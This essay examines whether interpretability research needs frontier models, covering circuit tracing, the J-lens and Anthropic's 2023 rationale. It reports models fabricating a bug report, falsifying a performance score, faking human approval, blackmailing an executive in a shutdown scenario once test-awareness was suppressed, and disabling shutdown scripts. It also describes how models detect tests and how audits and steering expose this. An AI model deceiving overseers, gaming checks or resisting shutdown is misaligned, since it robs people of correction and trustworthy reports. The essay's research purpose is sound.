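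### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the attribution graph contains two routes to that answer. In one, the model first works out that the state is Texas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the names of capitals more likely, which the researchers label "say a capital". That group and the Texas features together promote "Austin". The other route connects Dallas directly to Austin, as it would if the model had memorised a link between the two cities.

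The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

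They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they substituted these for the Texas features while the model processed the Dallas prompt, it output "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain that output.

The same method showed the model planning ahead in verse. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before it began the second line. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for a different final word, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan.

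### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they believe that even in those they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the failures follow from the method, which takes the attention patterns as given. When the model has to give the opposite of "small" in French, for example, features for "opposite" affect features for "large" by changing where attention heads attend, and the graph cannot show this. This gap is the reverse of the one in Anthropic's 2021 work, which could explain attention but left out the MLP layers.

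The tests on the original model are also only partly independent of the graph. The researchers hold features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues think there is a "very significant likelihood" that the method would miss the important computation when used for safety work. If an audit with these tools found no problem, they would count that as only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

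Studying two-step reasoning didn't require a frontier model. Anthropic released an open-source version of the tools after using it to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual representations in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, open-weight models with roughly two billion and one billion parameters. Two participants in its fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built the library, mentored by two of the original researchers. An outsider could have found a "Texas" step in such a model, but couldn't have shown that Claude uses one without access to Claude's internals.

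Computing power was a bigger obstacle. The part of the transcoder that reads from the residual stream needs 30 billion weights for every 1,000 dimensions, and the part that writes to the MLP outputs needs at least as many.

### A lens for unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a tool that needed much less compute. They started from the logit lens, Nostalgebraist's method for reading a model's prediction at an intermediate layer. The logit lens mostly gives nonsense in early layers, because those layers don't represent information in the same directions as the last one.

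Their "Jacobian lens", or J-lens, corrects for this. The researchers consider a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and calculate how it alters the final layer at that position and every later one. For a change this small, the effect is approximately a multiplication by a matrix, called the Jacobian. They average the matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

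Here h is the residual stream. To read an activation, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise it, and apply the unembedding as usual:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens. The averaging matters because a representation can have different effects in different texts. In a question about legs, a stronger representation of "spider" might make "8" more likely. Across many texts, its most consistent effect is to make the model more likely to output "spider" at some point.

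Each token has its own direction in each layer. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's mid-sized model, and repeated the main tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" with this calculation:

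c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V has two columns, the directions for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The two numbers in c measure how much of each direction the activation contains, and σ swaps them. If c is (3, 0), it becomes (0, 3), and the rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken step made the corresponding new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

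The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer "8", in which case the model would not need an intermediate step. To check, the researchers compared this swap with one that exchanged the answers directly. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the animal's direction were only carrying the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

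They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate step without using the lens, by averaging activations over texts that implied it. They then split this representation into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space in later layers. The remainder, though most of the representation, therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

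Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when many brain processes can access it. They claim that the two function similarly but take no position on whether models have experiences. As evidence, they removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. The heaviest version nearly eliminated two-step reasoning but had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice questions or judging the sentiment of a text.

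Removing Claude's J-space hurt its performance on school-level maths problems much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, probably because the written steps replaced some of what the J-space does. Anthropic's summary for general readers therefore overstates the effect when it describes Claude without its J-space as having "lost its higher-order cognitive functions".

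None of these experiments needs a model of Claude's size. The lens uses one matrix per layer, which anyone with the model's weights can calculate. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of fitted lenses, includes lenses for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. Each layer's matrix has about 26 million entries, and the matrices for all 62 listed layers take up about 3.3 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. The collection also covers a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose matrices are smaller because its residual stream is narrower.

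### Checkpoints

Pretraining on general text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a Claude model after each stage. In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the lens on the word "is" showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the post-trained model. In the base model it showed "pain", "now" and "feels", as it did for a safe dose. The base model can produce a reply similar to the post-trained model's, but it tends not to represent such a reaction until its own turn.

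In another experiment, the researchers told both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Both copied it perfectly, but the forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of the post-trained model's trials and 17% of the base model's. These words might be a response to the instruction rather than to failing at it, so the researchers are cautious about concluding that post-training taught the model to notice its own failure.

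Outsiders can make the same comparison, since developers of open-weight models often release both a base model and a post-trained one. It is harder for them to get checkpoints from a training run that produced bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues had four from an earlier project, in which MacDiarmid and others trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks:

- a baseline with ordinary training
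- the model after training on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat
- the model after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on Anthropic's production coding tasks
- the model after safety training

On 40 ordinary coding requests, the researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked highly in the lens just as the model began its reply. These words essentially never ranked highly in the baseline model, but they were common after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more common, and safety training only partly reversed this.

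This result is valuable mainly because it shows the order of events. Someone with only the last checkpoint could have found the warning signs but might have blamed reinforcement learning for all of them. An outside group could train an open-weight model on similar documents and save checkpoints, but it would have to replace Anthropic's production tasks with its own, and the results might then be weaker evidence of how commercial models go wrong.

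### Changing the training

If a model reasons using representations of things it might say, then teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even when nobody asks it to comment. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They took 10,000 tasks from Anthropic's production training environments and interrupted the model partway through each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it to reply with a short reflection based on the constitution, Anthropic's statement of principles for Claude. Only the reflection counted in the loss, so the training never rewarded the model for doing the task more honestly.

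They then measured honesty without interruption. One benchmark has 27 long transcripts in which an agent has failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and now has to report its progress. The other has 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contain a hidden order to deceive the user. A score of 0 means full disclosure and 1 means open deception.

| Model | Planted bugs | Role-plays |
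|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Haiku 4.5, ethics-related directions removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After reflection training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| After reflection training, ethics-related directions removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model was reading the benchmark prompts. Removing the directions for these words undid most of the improvement on the planted bugs. The role-play results are less clear, because removing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. Much of the trained model's increase may therefore have nothing to do with the reflections.

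For this work, the researchers needed a model whose training they could change, and an open-weight model would have been enough. The reflection training was ordinary fine-tuning on examples the model had generated, and Anthropic ran it on its smallest current model. The company's particular contribution was a large supply of realistic tasks.

### Auditing models before release

Anthropic used the J-lens on transcripts from its pre-release alignment audit of Opus 4.6. Before release, outsiders can examine a model only with the developer's permission. In one transcript, the model had to find a bug in an operating system's code and could not. It decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, then "fake" on the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

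In another transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file that stored the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In a third, the model had a second agent approve an action, then wrote a message passing this off as human approval. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote that message.

An auditor could have faulted the model for all of this from the transcripts alone, since they record the planted bug, the altered file and the false approval. The lens adds evidence that the model represented these actions as deceptive, which helps distinguish a lie from a mistake. That could change how seriously an auditor treats the behaviour, but a few chosen examples can't establish how often the lens would miss a deception or raise a false alarm.

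The lens can also help explain behaviour that is easy to misread. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 discusses a case in which an auditor gave the model invented search results, according to which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 left these results out of its answer and made up some good news about interpretability, so it might have been hiding criticism of its developer. But the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" when applied to the search results, which suggests that the model had taken them for an attempt to manipulate it. This explains why it left them out, though not why it made up the good news.

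An experiment on Sonnet 4.5 estimated how the model would behave if it didn't recognise a test. In the test scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

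| | Normal model | Test-related directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

A score of zero in an ordinary evaluation would therefore have been too reassuring. This kind of result could directly affect a safety verdict because it concerns what the model might do when it believes the stakes are real.

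This experiment doesn't cleanly measure hidden beliefs, because removing these directions also makes the model less likely to write that it is being tested, and what it writes affects its later reasoning. This change in what the model writes is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the normal model also never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. At the altered model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs would have included an attempt. The altered model still declined to blackmail in more than nine runs out of ten, usually on ethical grounds.

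Researchers need models with known problems to judge an auditing tool. Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in every conversation with the assistant. The J-lens, a different method, similarly showed "reward" and "bias" even on ordinary requests such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never showed them on a normally trained baseline. The logit lens found neither word in the misaligned model. An outside group could build such a test with an open-weight model, but success there would not guarantee that the tool works on an unreleased Claude.

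### What outsiders can run now

Anthropic's tools reached outsiders quickly. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* finds attribution graphs, displays them in the interface that Anthropic's researchers used, and lets users change features to see how the output responds. It requires pretrained transcoders, so users with modest computing power depend on larger groups to supply them. Google DeepMind has released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, so outsiders don't have to train their own.

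Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of open models, published replications and extensions of circuit tracing by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. It had an interactive version of the J-lens ready when the J-lens came out, and within days it added ten more models from the Gemma, Llama, GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Its staff noticed that swaps in the smaller models were easy to overdo.

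An outsider with no training budget can therefore repeat the spider experiment on a model with billions of parameters. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones. This delay matters little for studying how two-step reasoning works, since a researcher can wait a few months for a suitable open model. It matters more for finding out whether the newest models have become better at recognising when they are being tested, because the answer may be out of date by the time an open model is equally capable.

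Waiting for an open-weight model of the same ability does not help with an audit of a particular closed model. The open-weight model would have different training data and post-training, so it could be honest where Claude is not. It would also arrive after the company had decided whether to release the closed model.

### Did any finding need a large model?

The clearest evidence that frontier models help researchers make discoveries would be a mechanism that they found in a frontier model and then could not find in smaller ones. Several results from the two projects depend on model size, but none quite meets that standard.

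| Finding | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| The same features respond to a text and its translation | Less overlap in a smaller, less capable model | More overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, especially between languages with different scripts |
| Swapping an unspoken step changes the answer | 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 | 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Removing the J-space makes descriptions of experience more mechanical | Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before any such change | Clear effect in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |

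The translation result and the swaps both show effects that get stronger with model size. The smaller model already had features shared across languages. Swaps already worked more than half the time on Haiku 4.5, and their success rate did not rise further from Sonnet to Opus.

The last row comes closest. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the larger models to narrate their stream of consciousness, removing part of the J-space left the text fluent but with far less language about feelings and sensations. They never saw this in the smaller Haiku 4.5, but its writing became incoherent first, so the experiment could not show whether the effect was absent or just impossible to isolate. A gentler way of removing the J-space might reveal the effect.

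Most of the main J-lens findings also appear in small open-weight models, specifically Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and most clearly in the largest. But in two even smaller open-weight models, the 124 million and 355 million parameter versions of GPT-2, the J-lens is worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in almost every layer. It is also worse at recovering the few tokens after that, which is harder to explain because the J-lens is supposed to pick up what a model may say later.

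Still, this is a failure to predict tokens, and it leaves open whether GPT-2 passes intermediate steps between layers in a form that the lens cannot read. GPT-2 also differs from Claude in age, training data and post-training, so size may not be the reason. A better test would repeat the swaps on models that share their design and training data and differ only in size, such as the Pythia models.

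## Does the record weaken the case for training frontier models?

Anthropic had already published much of its work on tiny networks when it set out its reasons for training frontier models in March 2023. "Core views on AI safety" concedes that a commitment to experiments does not by itself require large models. Anthropic could imagine a situation in which small models were enough for safety research, but it gave five reasons for thinking that this is not the actual one:

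- Large models differ in kind from small ones, and the differences can appear suddenly.
- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question for a judge.
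- The company worries most about future models, so it needs to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

None of these reasons is about interpretability. The connection to it comes from the essay's footnote about developing models in-house. The essay later calls mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet". The main use of interpretability would be to distinguish a safe model from one that only behaves safely during testing, when both pass every test. Anthropic based its hope on earlier work on vision models, its own success with small language models, and the discovery of a mechanism that seemed to drive much of in-context learning.

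### The argument from small networks

These examples leave Anthropic open to an objection about training frontier models, which is expensive and pressures competitors to move faster. A lab that justifies this training by its safety research should be able to name research it could not have done otherwise. But the two-layer network behind the induction-head result would have cost about $40 to train, and outsiders published first on sparse autoencoders. If Anthropic's founding interpretability results did not come from frontier training, they cannot justify it.

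Anthropic's critics on the forum LessWrong, where the company also posted the essay, mostly based their objections on risk instead. One commenter on the post reconstructed the company's reasoning as follows. Safety research needs feedback from experiments, and testing an ability requires a model that has it. Some abilities appear only above a certain size, so a lab has to scale up to make progress. The commenter's example was three-digit addition, where accuracy had jumped from nearly 0% to 80% with a slight increase in model size.

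The reader drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that if nobody can predict when an ability will appear, a careful lab should stop scaling and work out what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In 2026 another reader looked back on this as a missed opportunity, because recent gains are vaguer than learning to do arithmetic and so harder to trace.

That proposal still needs models as large as GPT-4, but it doesn't require a safety lab to build the next one. The LessWrong user aysja made a similar point about a later post on Anthropic's strategy, asking why a lab slightly behind the frontier could not develop automated ways of attacking a model to find its faults, or techniques for controlling a model that might be unsafe. Staying slightly behind may have been Anthropic's original plan. A reader of the 2023 essay reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be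 near the front but not at the very front.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough answer to aysja's question. The 2023 essay expected the compute used to train the largest models to grow about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. A lab six months behind would then have about half the leader's compute. When a LessWrong reader asked about sudden jumps in dangerous abilities, Anthropic replied that even abrupt changes with model size tend to happen over roughly tenfold changes in compute. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two is about 30% of a factor of ten, so when the leading model had completed such a change, the lab behind would already have seen about 70% of it.

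This calculation weakens the argument that a lab needs to be first, but not the argument that it needs large models. It leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would widen the gap. Anthropic also said it could not rule out changes much more abrupt than those it had seen.

The argument from small networks also has weaknesses. It depends on large models having contributed nothing to the early results, but Elhage and colleagues wrote that experiments on large models had informed their framework. It also covers only one of the six research directions that Anthropic listed in 2023. We can't infer from a discovery about attention heads in a two-layer network whether Constitutional AI works on a small model, because a model has to be able to criticise an answer before anyone can test the method on it.

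A lab that studies only small networks could still speed up AI. A LessWrong reader pointed out that Stanford researchers had cited Anthropic's work on transformer circuits as motivation for Hyena, an architecture meant to handle longer texts than a transformer can and to need less compute to train. Anthropic replied that it doesn't treat any area of research as automatically safe to publish and weighs each release separately.

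In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and worries that interpretability will lose. Critics can also argue, then, that a company training frontier models is speeding up the side it wants to lose. Amodei's defence is that AI is so valuable that he doubts companies could slow down to address the risk, even if they all operated in democracies. If competitors would build equally capable models anyway, Anthropic would achieve little by abstaining. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how those competitors would behave, which experiments on induction heads can't settle.

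### Does scale change what researchers find?

The early results bear directly on the claim that large models differ in kind from small ones. Olsson and colleagues found a sharp difference between models with one layer and two, but a much smaller one between models with two layers and 40.

That comparison didn't reveal that function-vector heads matter more in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt found this by comparing open models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their result is a good reason to study a range of sizes, but it doesn't show that the range has to include frontier models.

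In the LessWrong discussion, Anthropic mentioned induction heads as an example of a model's properties changing quickly. That change happens within a single training run, even in a two-layer network, so it is a reason to save frequent checkpoints rather than to train a bigger model.

The early results have almost no bearing on dangers that arise only near human level. Nobody expects a two-layer network to deceive its developers, so finding no deception in one is uninformative. Anthropic still planned to use small models to study these dangers. In its 2023 essay, it proposed deliberately training traits such as deception into models too weak to be dangerous, then measuring how the tendencies vary with scale. It said it didn't plan to do this with models capable of serious harm. It also suggested on LessWrong that models might try to deceive people before they were any good at it, in which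 case smaller models or earlier checkpoints could provide a warning.

The company's case can therefore hold even if small models are useful for studying danger, because someone still has to test whether their results extrapolate to larger ones. If researchers measure a tendency at five small sizes and predict its strength at a larger sixth, someone has to train the sixth model to find out whether the prediction was right.

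### Confirmation and application

A more moderate reading is that small networks are enough to discover mechanisms, while frontier models are needed to confirm them at scale and put them to use. Amodei comes close to this view. He writes that academics and independent researchers can study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources, but his long-term aim is a "brain scan" of the most capable models. He thinks such a scan would probably reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and he expects scans to play a key part in deciding how to test and deploy these models.

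Amodei also explains why the developer's role matters by comparing interpretability to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training to measure performance fairly. If a company trained a model until its interpretability scans looked clean, the model might learn to produce clean scans without becoming safer. He therefore advises against training production models on the output of interpretability tools, and against repeatedly adjusting a training run in response to scans. An outsider who scans the finished model can't tell from the scan alone whether the company followed this advice.

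The clearest example of applied interpretability is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from the competing lab Google DeepMind, reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one.

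Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. To make one, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in the property of interest and subtract the activations:

v = h(prompt that looks like a test) − h(prompt that looks real)

They then remove some of that direction while the model takes the real evaluation:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is an activation and α sets the strength of the change. Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases with the vector subtracted. Google DeepMind adds that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that sparse autoencoders did no better despite the work researchers had put into them.

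The method needs almost no computing power, and anyone can use it on an open-weight model. Lindsey's team had access to the internals of an unreleased model that behaved differently when tested, but outsiders did not. Google DeepMind says researchers had predicted such behaviour for years but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025. This supports Anthropic's claim about dangers in capable models more strongly than anything in the early interpretability papers undermines it.

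The 8% figure may be flawed because the direction for "this is a test" might also contain something related to bad behaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misconduct instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. The need for a frontier model may also be temporary. According to the same post, researchers can now create evaluation awareness in open models by training them on synthetic documents.

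Using this case to justify frontier training is also somewhat circular. Anthropic had to audit Sonnet 4.5 because it had built the model. The audit supports the decision to build it only if the lessons help with other models that someone would have built anyway. They plausibly do, since Google DeepMind is using the case to plan its own research, but that benefit comes from publishing the method.

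### Are the small-network results useful?

Both the argument from small networks and Anthropic's defence depend on the early results having some value for safety. If they have none, their low cost doesn't show that useful safety research is cheap.

Neel Nanda, one of the four main contributors to the 2021 framework, now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argues for testing methods on measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, describing them as boring but effective. His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

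His team's experience with sparse autoencoders explains part of this change. The team hoped an autoencoder could turn any activation into something readable. But in the first six months after "Towards Monosemanticity", it learned little about whether that was possible, because it measured how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders rebuilt activations, and nobody knew how small the error had to be for the result to be useful. The team learned more from practical tests, such as the comparison with linear probes, though it still found autoencoders good for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

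Google DeepMind's team is especially wary of small networks. It doesn't count toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small among the settings it expects to be reliably useful, because they differ so much from frontier models that researchers may end up studying quirks of the small models. It accepts that good projects can use them but asks for a stronger justification. The team credits people outside the AI companies with making similar arguments earlier, including Stephen Casper, a longstanding critic of how interpretability researchers evaluate their work. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, likewise recommends working on problems that matter instead of only on toy problems chosen to illustrate a method, though it predicts that deep causal theories will eventually lead to new techniques.

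*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard, which requires interpretability to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, favors whatever research does best on the chosen task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Google DeepMind concedes part of this. Its team members disagree about how much undirected research to support, but the team thinks some of the field should continue with it.

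The history of the 2021 paper gives the objection some support. Its methods would probably have failed any practical test at the time because they couldn't handle MLP layers, yet four years later Anthropic's circuit tracing reused the step of holding attention patterns fixed. But the value of that reuse depends on the value of circuit tracing, which worked well on only about a quarter of prompts.

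Amodei acknowledges a gap between theory and practical value, and describes an exercise meant to help close it. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, and several others tried to find it. Multiple teams succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Google DeepMind admires the work but points out that the investigators had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, and such a search might not work on a flaw that nobody planted.

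If sceptics are right that interpretability has so far done little for safety, then its results from tiny networks can't show that frontier models are unnecessary. Anthropic would also have to rely on its reasons other than interpretability to defend training them.

### What a few famous cases can prove

Induction heads, superposition and dictionary learning make a poor sample because one company published all three, many of the same people worked on them, and dictionary learning was a response to superposition.

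These results refute the claim that researchers can discover mechanisms only in large models, since one counterexample is enough. They are much weaker evidence about how often a large model is necessary. If half of all mechanisms could be discovered only in large models, three picked at random would still all be discoverable in small networks one time in eight.

These three results are also not a random sample. They are famous partly because the networks were small enough for readers to follow the explanation, so choosing well-known results favours tiny networks. Researchers can only find mechanisms for things a network can do. They can find copying in a two-layer network, which can copy a surname, but they could never have found the mechanisms for planning a rhyme or recognising a safety test there.

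Another limitation is that outsiders can now download larger models than they could in 2021, so it would be unfair to judge the decision to found a frontier lab by what is available today. The 2023 footnote contrasts access through a public interface with developing models in-house and doesn't mention downloading one, but this omission was more reasonable when Anthropic started. The largest public model in Tom Lieberum's 2022 replication was about a fifth the size of Anthropic's largest research model. By 2024, Crosbie and Shutova could use an open model larger than any in Anthropic's study.

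One LessWrong reader argued that judging whether frontier models are necessary requires knowing which safety problems are missing from smaller models, and that the people most likely to know this already train frontier models, a problem that more data would not easily solve. The reader was therefore inclined to trust Anthropic's judgement, but found that uncomfortable.

### Access, training and selling

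The 2023 essay argues that Anthropic must develop large models because it needs to work with them. But studying a capable model, training one and selling one are different activities. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and prioritized safety research over releasing it. For months, it had a large model that it could study without selling. It began to release Claude only after the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

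When Anthropic's essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first comment questioned the purpose of releasing Claude at all and said that if the aim was to pay for safety research, the company should say so. Another reader recalled that a limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, which the reader called Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested. That timing is consistent with a need for money, but it is one person's recollection and doesn't establish a motive.

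Anthropic says it goes beyond research because an organisation needs experience of building new safety techniques into real systems. This may be true, but it has little to do with whether interpretability requires a frontier model. Selling models also changes a company's incentives. In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak finds the essay unpersuasive, partly because it never discusses the strong incentives that founders, funders and employees will have to speed up.

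Training a frontier model doesn't give a lab access to anyone else's. Google DeepMind ran into this problem while investigating why models sometimes resist being shut down. In its experiment, a model working through maths problems learned that it would be shut down before finishing, and it could disable the shutdown script. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did so even when asked to allow the shutdown. From the model's written reasoning, the team concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the team specified in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

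The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could only speculate about the cause, since those models are closed. Its own investigation of Gemini required a frontier model but no analysis of weights, so an outsider could have done much the same without training a model, wherever a provider shows users a model's full reasoning.

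Outside researchers could also get access to frontier models with the developer's permission. In a 2023 essay, Anthropic announced plans to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. If companies also let outside researchers read weights and activations, those researchers could apply interpretability to frontier models without training any. But they would depend on the company's consent, which a lab that trains its own model does not need. Now that open-weight models exist, this assured access to one model is probably the best remaining argument for in-house development.

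Anthropic may also have strategic reasons for training frontier models that don't depend on where induction heads were discovered. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, an outsider's account of its strategy, lists two such reasons, which are having a say when governments and companies decide on AI policy and using roughly human-level AI to help with safety research.

### Observations that would decide between the readings

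Researchers could test each reading against future results. The thresholds in the table are somewhat arbitrary, but anyone who fixed them in advance could check whether they were met.

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery needs frontier models | Two independent groups fail to find a mechanism from a frontier model in any open model trained with less than a tenth of the compute, using the same method | Over several years, every mechanism first reported in a frontier model also turns up in such open models |
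| Small networks are enough for discovery | In a complete list of replicated mechanisms, most appear in networks that one processor can train in a week, and their discoverers had not already seen them in larger models | Most of the discoverers got the idea from a larger model |
| The advantage is in confirmation and application | In blind audits, teams with a model's internals find hidden flaws more often than equally skilled teams with only its outputs | The two groups of teams do equally well |
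| The practical value is unproven | Prompting, probes and simple steering match or beat methods developed on small networks, on tasks chosen beforehand | A method developed on small networks reveals a serious flaw in a production model that the simpler methods missed, and the model's later behaviour confirms it |

The test of small networks needs a complete list of results, because a list of famous ones would have the same bias as the present sample. It also needs laboratory records, because researchers seldom report in published papers which model first gave them the idea. Blind audits are easier to arrange, and Anthropic's exercise with planted flaws is close to the right design.

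Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To check whether it has met that goal, the company could record what its tools find before each release and compare the record with the problems users and researchers discover afterwards. "Most" would mean more than half of those problems. Anthropic would also have to publish the false alarms, because a tool that reported every possible problem in every model would otherwise pass.
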